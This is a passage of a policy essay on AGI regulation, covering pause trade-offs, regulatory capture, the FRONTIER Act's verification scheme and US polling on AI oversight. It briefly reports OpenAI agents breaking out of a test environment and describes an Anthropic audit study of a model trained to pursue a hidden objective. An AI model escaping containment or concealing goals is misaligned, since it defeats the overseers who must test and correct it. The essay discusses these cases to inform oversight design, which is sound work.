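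Rules that push AGI work elsewhere make an accident more likely only if the work goes somewhere less careful and enough of it moves to change who finishes first. McGinnis's example of a garage no longer fits well, because training a frontier model now takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide and slow to move. Belrose expects enforcement to become harder as hardware gets cheaper and smaller, which suggests that a limit on training might work for some years but not indefinitely.

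Rules on selling AI models are harder to escape than rules on training them. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, so a company can't escape it by moving its offices unless it also gives up its European customers. Secret work is a more serious problem, and to address it Kokotajlo proposes requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do.

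Some of Belrose's readers saw a national pause as a stopgap until other countries joined. Belrose replied that they couldn't assume others would join, and had to consider whether a pause that stayed national would be worse than no pause. By contrast, Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that if every government removes its safeguards for fear of falling behind foreign rivals, the resulting race "breeds shared danger".

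### What piles up during a pause

A pause in training doesn't stop chip makers from improving their chips. Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after twenty years. Once the pause ended, developers could use all of this extra capacity, which researchers call a hardware overhang, at once. New methods can accumulate too, since researchers can test them on small models and save them for later.

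Developers would then pass through several levels of capability in the time one normally takes. Belrose thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from jumps like this. When each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can find a fault, fix it and use the older, well-tested model to help check the new one. A sudden jump leaves them little time to do this.

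The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. By Belrose's figures, chips would improve by about a third during a one-year pause and by 5% to 7% during the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei has proposed. The overhang would be larger for a company that bought extra chips while it waited. A government could lift the limit in stages, but Belrose answers that progress would still be faster than if there had been no pause, and that politicians would probably lift the limit hurriedly or haphazardly.

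The overhang makes an accident more likely overall only if the testing time lost after the pause outweighs the safety work done during it. Belrose expects that work to be poor. She writes that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent their time on theory and toy experiments, much of which proved useless. She expects that researchers limited to GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already align fairly well, would drift back into speculation.

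This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, and the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 gave researchers a failure to study. Researchers would still miss any fault that appears only in more powerful models, but they would have plenty of work to do on current ones.

Belrose also assumes that progress is gradual when nobody interferes. She expected this partly because each extra unit of computing power improves a model less than the previous unit did. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development, progress could be abrupt even without a pause, and it might be less abrupt if companies waited before using a new model for research.

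### Safety researchers and paperwork

Few people understand how frontier models fail. If a developer assigns them to paperwork, they do less research, and an agency that needs its own experts would have to recruit from the same group. Belrose expects that under a pause, officials would have to approve safety research because it might also make models more capable, and that the approval process would slow this research as the Food and Drug Administration slows medical research. Neither she nor Tabarrok gives staffing figures from a frontier developer, so it is hard to say how much research would be lost.

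Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers and a new law takes up a fifth of their time. If they spend that time writing reports that repeat what the team already knew, the company loses the work of 20 researchers until it can hire and train more. If the law makes them run a test that managers would have skipped, they may find more dangers than they would have through the research they gave up. The law makes an accident more likely only if the required work is less useful than the work it replaces and the company can't make up the difference by hiring.

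Reporting can be close to research. For example, Kokotajlo would require a developer to publish the goals and constraints its AI is supposed to have, along with its reasons for believing the AI has them. This would take up the time of the developer's best people. But outsiders would at least find out if the company's only argument is that it trained the model to behave well and has seen no evidence of deception.

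### Rules that fall behind the technology

A legislature that asked well-known AGI experts for advice in 2016 might have passed a law for the wrong kind of machine. Belrose says the core argument of Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* has aged poorly, and that researchers now mostly consider a research programme begun by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2016 irrelevant to modern AI. One reader objected that Bostrom does discuss machines that learn their values. Still, the example suggests that a rule can become obsolete even when the people who write it know the subject well.

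An obsolete test costs money but does no other harm if the company also runs a better one. It makes an accident more likely if it leaves no time for the better test, or if officials treat a pass as proof of safety. California and New York avoid writing test methods into law by relying on each company's own safety framework, which the company can revise as the technology changes.

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

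Critics of early AI rules cite the first half of the dilemma. *Regulating AI*, an American Enterprise Institute interview with Bronwyn Howell, includes a version of the argument. Before a new medicine goes on sale, researchers know who it might hurt (the patients who take it) and have some idea of which dose is unsafe. To take precautions against AI, regulators would have to know which harms to look for, and they may not.

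Supporters cite the second half. If governments wait until the harms of AGI are obvious, companies and armies may already depend on it. If a system has escaped human control, it may be too late to correct the mistake. Belrose quotes Yudkowsky's view that people have to get AGI right on the first critical try. She agrees this would be true if progress were abrupt, which is why she is so worried about causing a jump.

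Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. By that standard, a legislature can try a reporting duty at little risk, since it can repeal the duty later. A rule that drives researchers abroad is riskier because repealing it won't easily bring them back. Leaving AI unregulated can also lead to irreversible decisions, since a company that lets the public download a powerful model can't take it back.

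### Incumbents and the knowledge to write rules

When Amodei published his outline for legislation in November 2026, David Sacks called it "regulatory capture". Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto adviser until March and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. He argues that assessments and audits cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so a giant with one family of models can afford them, but businesses that make many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A $10 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and all the revenue of a company that earns $10 million.

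Lawmakers can exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, as New York does, but Sacks doubts that such exemptions will last. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his complaint that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the rate of improvement Belrose cites, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in five years, so many more companies would cross a fixed threshold. But exempting small models is also risky. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and alter, because they may end up with few safeguards.

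If rules drive out small competitors, prices may rise and a few companies may become more powerful, but an accident doesn't necessarily become more likely. In the race models discussed earlier, more competitors meant more pressure to skip safety, so having fewer could even help. Regulatory capture makes an accident more likely if the remaining companies use their influence to get weak standards or a law that protects them from lawsuits.

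*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the companies to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability. Amodei also wants to keep liability. Sacks added that companies afraid of superintelligence could agree not to build it, and shouldn't ask for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". But rivals that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, and a company that slows down alone may lose the race. His advice is hard to follow unless the companies can make a legal and binding agreement.

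A company can end up writing the rules without bribing anyone. A leak in October revealed that Anthropic had given a few congressional offices a draft bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, explaining that policymakers had wanted to see what its ideas could look like as legislation. Those offices were getting help from a company they might soon regulate. Mowshowitz, who usually favours regulation, thought the terms were bad and worried that Congress would treat them as a starting point.

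Other supporters of regulation have the same worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Kokotajlo wrote in 2024 that rules based on testing models and reducing the dangers found were at high risk of capture, and might spare the large companies that most needed to slow down. He left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned about this. He finds a pause attractive because a simple rule is harder to capture than a complicated one, though he doubted that a pause would happen. Belrose expects companies to find loopholes in a pause too, for example by building models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently.

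Companies can also capture a government that chooses not to regulate. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and its article *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* takes its title from his view. Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of holding extensive AI investments while steering policy to the industry's benefit. His argument about fixed costs may still be correct, but his investments give him a financial interest in opposing these rules, as Anthropic may have one in supporting them.

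### What else governments want

Tabarrok's main objection is that governments have the wrong incentives, and better technical advice wouldn't fix this. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country and after the next election, so politicians have little reason to prevent it but strong reasons to seek military advantage and please small, well-organised groups. He expects governments to restrict private AI while building AI into weapons, policing and propaganda, much as they restricted civilian nuclear power while building bombs.

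In a comment under Tabarrok's post on another forum, David Mathers argued that a government can choose how much to restrict companies separately from how much to spend on military AI. Refusing to regulate OpenAI would not stop the Pentagon from developing AI. Since companies do much of the basic research, slowing them would also slow the military. Tabarrok's mechanism therefore raises the chance of an accident only if regulation gives officials powers or models they would not otherwise have, and the officials handle these less carefully than a company would.

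Mathers also thought Tabarrok too pessimistic about officials. In 2024 the US commerce secretary had appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to a senior post at the government's new AI safety institute. The June 2026 executive order gives Tabarrok some support, because it left out the institute's successor. But Tabarrok wrote that no government would seriously consider regulating misalignment, and New York has since passed a law that covers models evading their developer's control.

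Tabarrok gives two examples of how a campaign for safety can go wrong. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. The other is the National Environmental Policy Act, a great victory for American environmentalists. Tabarrok says that it now blocks clean energy, because oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack. A reader called tlevin replied that one law that backfired doesn't show how often such laws do, and that Tabarrok would have to explain why AI rules should turn out like that one and not like the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals, which tlevin considers successes.

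Another commenter, cousin_it, asked why anyone would trust companies that care about next quarter's profit over politicians who care about the next election. Tabarrok replied that owners do care about the future, because it affects what their property is worth today. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. This is a good argument about harm to the farm itself, but a share price doesn't reflect harm to other people unless the company expects to pay for it.

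The most extreme danger critics raise is permanent tyranny. Belrose thinks a worldwide pause would need a world authority strong enough to enforce it, and that this authority might never give up its power. She would oppose the pause for this reason even if every country joined. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarian rule, supports a pause partly because AGI itself makes tyranny more likely and people need time to prevent it. Belrose's objection applies mainly to a worldwide ban, and much less to a law that makes companies report accidents.

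Critics and supporters also differ over how dangerous AGI would be without rules. Kokotajlo agrees that regulation often goes badly, but thinks AGI without it would be even more dangerous. The AI researcher Richard Ngo answered that people who put the chance of catastrophe near 10% have reason to fear the rules favoured by people who put it above 80%, because governments might become totalitarian or be worse than companies at aligning AI. Kokotajlo replied by comparing regulation to surgery on a patient who seems likely to die without it.

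Suppose a rule is equally likely to work, removing a quarter of the risk from AGI, or to backfire, adding five percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 80% without the rule would expect the rule to lower it to 72.5%. Someone who puts it at 10% would expect the rule to raise it to 11.25%. The rule lowers the expected risk only if the starting estimate is above 20%, so these two people can agree about how often rules backfire and still disagree about whether to pass this one.

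In response, Kokotajlo supports rules that are less likely to backfire, such as reporting duties, rather than AI regulation in general. Critics sometimes oppose narrow rules too. Salib (2025) is sceptical of most AI regulation himself. But in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, he finds it puzzling that some writers agree that AI could kill millions and that targeted laws are needed, yet oppose such a law when a legislature considers one.

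## The case for letting the public set the aims and specialists write the rules

McGinnis wanted panels of scientists, rather than officials, to choose which AI safety projects the government funds. The third position in the debate divides rule-making in a similar way. Elected politicians and lay members decide how much risk is acceptable and who has to prove what, while specialists decide how to test a model and interpret the results.

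Setting aims and writing rules require different qualifications. An engineer may be the best person to estimate that a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster. Her training doesn't tell her whether that risk is worth taking, or give her the right to take it for everyone else. A voter can't make the estimate, but he has as much right as she does to say what risk he will accept.

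People also don't need technical training to decide who carries the burden of proof, though that decision determines whether a developer can release a model when the tests are inconclusive.

### Ways to divide the work

The oldest arrangement is for a legislature to write a goal into law and create an agency whose expert staff turn it into detailed rules. In the United States, the agency usually publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule with the force of law. It can revise the rule without waiting for the legislature, which partly answers the complaint that laws fall behind the technology. Congress keeps control through the statute, the budget and public hearings.

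Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested another arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a ceiling on accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy regulation from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete for customers, so they have a reason to invent methods that are cheaper or less disruptive. Officials have to measure whether each regulator's customers achieve the outcomes, and take away its licence if they don't, but they don't have to design a test.

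This should work best where accidents are common enough to count. A government could compare the crash rates of self-driving cars under two regulators within months. Severe AGI accidents would be much rarer. Suppose a lenient regulator's customers have a 1% chance of a severe accident each year and a strict regulator's customers have a 0.1% chance. The chance of no severe accident in five years is then 95% under the lenient regulator and 99.5% under the strict one. The government probably couldn't tell from accidents which regulator was stricter, though developers would soon notice which was easier to satisfy. Officials would have to look at near misses or examine the regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

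The government could also assign the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by developers or vendors they select. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them through fees from developers that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company. Those developers couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor or drop a strict one.

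Experimental evidence for this kind of change comes from a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the trial, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone. It also relied on repeat measurements of chimney emissions, and nobody has an equally reliable way to measure the danger from AGI.

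### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. Developers could have to pay up to $1 million a day for violations. The Commerce Department's testing centre would license private "independent verification organizations" to assess developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would also let the centre pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale and raise its budget from $15 million to $100 million a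 year.

Under the draft, Congress would define a catastrophe, the developer would say when a model might cause one, and experts would check the developer's work. Most of the opposition was to a different clause, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed that clause.

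In July, Obernolte and Trahan put a revised version of the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending when LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded its status. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides the decisions about the largest developers like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
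|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | Congress (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage) |
| How much risk is acceptable | Congress (the model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk) |
| What a safety framework must contain | An under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Which abilities make a model dangerous | The developer, in its framework |
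| How to test whether the safeguards are adequate | A licensed verifier, under a plan the under secretary approves |
| Whether they are adequate | The verifier |
| Whether to suspend a model in an emergency | The secretary of commerce |
| Whether a final suspension was lawful | A federal court in Washington |

The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have fourteen days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether the fixes are enough. If the verifier believed that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

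The secretary could then suspend the model's training, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need their agreement, so a generalist politician could overrule the government's own specialist. A company that broke an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Han and colleagues' model supports this kind of power, since it can stop a careless developer from winning the race.

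The July text would exempt AGI developers without revenue from outside verification and audits. A developer would need a licensed verifier only if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Smaller companies above a lower limit would hire an auditor to check that they follow their own framework, but the newsletter Policy Gradients notes that nobody would have to judge whether that framework is adequate. Both limits require revenue as well as spending, so a company that spent $15 billion trying to build AGI and sold nothing would fall below both. It would still have to report critical incidents and obey emergency orders.

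The bill's July text would have barred states from placing their own duties on developers in areas such as transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state laws in place, as would two newer bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

One of these is the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. On November 19 they released an outline that includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said they were still asking experts and safety leaders to advise on the wording. A discussion draft followed in the first week of December,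 when Senator Adam Schiff also presented the MONITOR Act.

According to Hashim and colleagues, each of the three bills would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. They consider FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three. MONITOR would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under FRONTIER's July text, a developer could release a model unless the secretary intervened, and the government would have to show at a hearing that the evidence supported its order.

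Senators had tried to write their own bill in September. One idea was a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, campaign groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told Senate leaders that government must set the standards and that independent audits must be compulsory. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any bill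 not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

### Whom Americans would trust

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. They used the American Life Panel, run by the research organisation RAND, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI at six or higher, and 48% chose ten.

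The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most popular answer. Of those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. This is surprising because 72% of respondents had rated American leadership in AI at six or higher.

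In Sargent and colleagues' regression, people who cared more about monitoring were more likely to favour international control. Each extra point on the monitoring scale was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. Each extra point of concern about China leading in AI was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government.

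The question imperfectly measures whom people would trust as a regulator. Someone might want a company to operate a model and a government agency to inspect it. The researchers interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion or preferring not to answer, but some people who chose it may distrust every institution on the list. The list also left out independent experts.

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, did offer that option in October 2026, when it asked Americans to pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted nobody on the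 list.

Because people could pick three options, the 48% doesn't mean that half the country would choose experts over an agency. "Independent experts" is also an attractive description of people who haven't been named. Some voters would object to the members of a real panel because of their past employers, funders or public opinions. The poll suggests that the public would accept a large role for specialists, but it can't show that specialists would make AGI safer.

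### Where aims run into methods

The FRONTIER Act's test for acceptable risk leaves specialists to decide some of the aims that the public is meant to set. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of killing a million people, and would save 5,000 lives by speeding up drug research. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, so the model passes if every life counts equally. Many people would give up more to avoid one enormous disaster than the same number of scattered deaths, and they might reject the model. The July text requires verifiers to consider the probability and size of both benefits and risks, but doesn't specify how to compare them. A private firm would have to make that moral choice unless the under secretary made it first in regulations.

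Congress could instead set a numerical limit, such as a one in a million chance of catastrophe per year. Specialists would then have even more influence, because nobody knows how to measure so small a chance for AGI. Two verifiers applying the same limit could reach opposite verdicts on the same model if one counted only the dangers that appeared in tests and the other added a large allowance for dangers the tests missed. To control the result, politicians would also have to say how verifiers should treat uncertainty, and they would need specialists to explain what each choice implies.

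The division can be useful even if aims and rules overlap. The July text requires verifiers to describe their methods in reports that developers must publish with limited redactions. A legislator who saw that a verifier had ignored untested dangers could ask why, and Congress could change the rule.

Politicians can also end up making technical choices. The July text applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the under secretary may raise that number but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the government's experts can't extend the rule to those models and will have to ask Congress to do it.

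There may also be no adequate test to delegate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist. Under FRONTIER's July text, the under secretary may license a verifier only after finding that every part of its plan is adequate to keep risk acceptable, and the largest developers don't have to hire one until a year after the first licence. If no verifier could meet that standard, the duty to hire one would never begin unless the under secretary relaxed the standard, and then the licence could create false assurance. Congress could avoid this choice by setting a fixed start date and telling verifiers to report what they can't test.

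### Pay and access

Under the July text, developers would choose and pay their verifiers. The under secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and could order another assessment to check an earlier one. But only a handful of companies are large enough to need a verifier. If a verifier had four equal clients, offending one could cost it a quarter of its income. Companies already face a similar choice. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

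The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might agree to assess a product that could do a billion dollars of damage without some protection, but under this bill a careless verifier would risk mainly its licence and reputation.

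What evaluators can find depends on how much access they have to a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. This was one exercise with only four teams, but it suggests that an evaluator who sees only what a customer sees may miss the kind of fault that matters most.

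FRONTIER's July text would give verifiers timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Developers could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier would have to describe any important limits in its report. A company that refused access could be fined $1 million a day, which would reach New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation in three days. The clearinghouse proposal deals more directly with auditors' pay, but an assigned auditor would need similar legal rights of access. Assigning auditors also separates the judging of safety from the company that profits. American regulators lost that separation when they let Boeing's own staff certify parts of its aircraft.

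### Choosing the experts

Someone without technical training still has to decide which experts to trust. Under FRONTIER's July text, expert panels would advise on licences, but an under secretary appointed by the secretary of commerce would make the decisions. A secretary who wanted lenient tests could appoint a lenient specialist, so Tabarrok's objection about politicians' incentives still stands.

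The existing testing centre shows how political control can extend to the specialists. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A president has a democratic claim to help set the aims. But if staff expect trouble when a model's test results embarrass a favoured company, they may soften those results, and then even the president won't know how dangerous the model is.

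American law may be making agencies in general less independent. The Federation of American Scientists worries about two Supreme Court cases. *Loper Bright* ended the practice of judges deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. The Federation's proposed clearinghouse would keep the auditors outside government, but officials would still oversee it and someone would have to appoint its leaders. Britain's embryo authority instead puts lay members and specialists on the same board.

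Officials can sometimes judge an expert's results even when they can't judge the expert's reasoning. They could ask one laboratory to hide a known fault in a model, as the Anthropic researchers did, and license only the evaluators who find it. They could also give the same model to two evaluators who don't know about each other and compare their reports. Officials don't need to understand machine learning to use either check. But the first requires a trustworthy specialist to plant the fault, and an evaluator who finds a planted fault may miss one that nobody has thought of.

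## Whether public opinion about advanced AI is sound enough to guide policy

If the public is to decide how much risk from AGI is acceptable, people's answers shouldn't depend heavily on how a pollster words the question or on what was in the news that week. Pollsters usually ask about AI in general, so most of what they learn applies to AGI only indirectly.

### What people want

In a poll of 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly, according to Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, ran the poll. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect American workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers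 on both.

In the same week, Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,202 adults for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The answer is more informative because the question mentioned a possible slowdown, but the question didn't specify how long the delay would be or what people would miss because of it.

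Nearly three quarters of respondents (73%) were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When the pollsters asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The two dangers need different rules. To prevent misuse, a company can control who uses a model and which requests the model refuses. To prevent a loss of control, the company also has to monitor models it hasn't released, such as the OpenAI agents that escaped during a test. A legislature that acted only on the more common worry, misuse, might regulate released models and ignore what companies do with models before release.

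*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair, which made them choose between things they might want. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg compared the choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

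People chose safety proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much, with people slightly preferring government control and international rules. Safety led in all seven countries, though in China the lead was small enough to be due to chance. The majority is much smaller than Quinnipiac's 86%, probably because choosing safety meant giving up something else of value. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the experiment doesn't show how people would weigh safety against the benefits of AGI.

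Respondents who knew more about AI were more likely to want regulation, which fits the Future of Life Institute's finding about Americans. But people with high incomes, good educations and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation by a smaller margin than everyone else. Knowing more about AI may make people more confident that it needs rules without making them want the most cautious ones.

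### How much depends on the question

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls about the speed of AI. A majority in each poll wanted AI to move more slowly, but the size of that majority varied by 22 percentage points.

| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
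| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

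The lowest and highest figures come from polls taken about a week apart. CBS listed slowing down and stopping as options without giving a reason for either. Quinnipiac added the words "until their safety can be evaluated" to both options, so someone with no objection to AI research could choose one just to have companies check first. The share who wanted a complete stop was 12% in the CBS poll and 30% in Quinnipiac's. The polls also used different methods, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

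The alternative that a poll offers can matter even more. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). One policy was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Support for it differed by 42 points between the two questions, even though the same people answered both over the same two days.

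Yet 82% of these voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, which is close to what the ban would require. An agree-or-disagree question offers no competing option, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. A campaigner could cite this survey to claim that either 82% or 21% of voters want to hold back the most powerful AI.

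In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked about something closer to AGI. It gave 2,000 adults short definitions of expert-level and superhuman AI, then asked what should happen. 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted developers to go as fast as possible. Almost the same share as the 64% preferred a ban to no regulation in the later survey, and some of the 64% might also have switched to mandatory standards if they had been offered that option.

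Advocacy groups' polling figures are often close to those of neutral pollsters, although the groups have a reason to choose questions that produce large majorities. The AI Policy Institute found that 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, while Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% among 3,488 adults in the same month. The 71% support the institute found for mandatory testing before release is lower than Quinnipiac's figure for independent standards. The institute's sample is less reliable than a random one because it came from online panels that people join voluntarily, but there is no sign here that this greatly exaggerated support for rules.

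On each of the institute's eight questions about federal oversight, between 59% and 78% of respondents were in favor, at least two and a half times as many as were opposed. Legislators can therefore be fairly confident that most voters want outside safety requirements, but much less confident about whether they want a ban.

Public support also doesn't show that a rule is feasible. The institute's most popular idea, with 86% in favour, was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Respondents weren't told how the switch would work, and researchers still regard reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. Lawmakers could adopt the voters' aim, but specialists would have to find out whether any developer can meet it.

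### What people worry about

Agreeing with a statement about safety takes a few seconds and requires no sacrifice, so it reveals little about what a person would give up for safety or how often they think about it.

People name many fears about AI besides severe accidents. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear in every state. Nationally, 64% feared it, and 56% feared that people would come to depend on AI to think for them. Nearly half put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI.

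*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports similar results. In June and July 2026, 69% of adults expected that over the next ten years AI would have a negative effect on privacy, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. In an earlier round of the same survey, 57% expected it to help medical research. The survey covered thirteen areas of life but not the risk of a catastrophe, so it can't show where people would rank that risk.

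This makes a vague public demand for "AI safety" easy to satisfy with rules that have little to do with AGI. A government could pass good laws on privacy, children and redundancy pay, and many voters would feel that it had dealt with AI, even though none of those laws would require a developer to test whether its next model can escape from a laboratory.

### Whether opinions last

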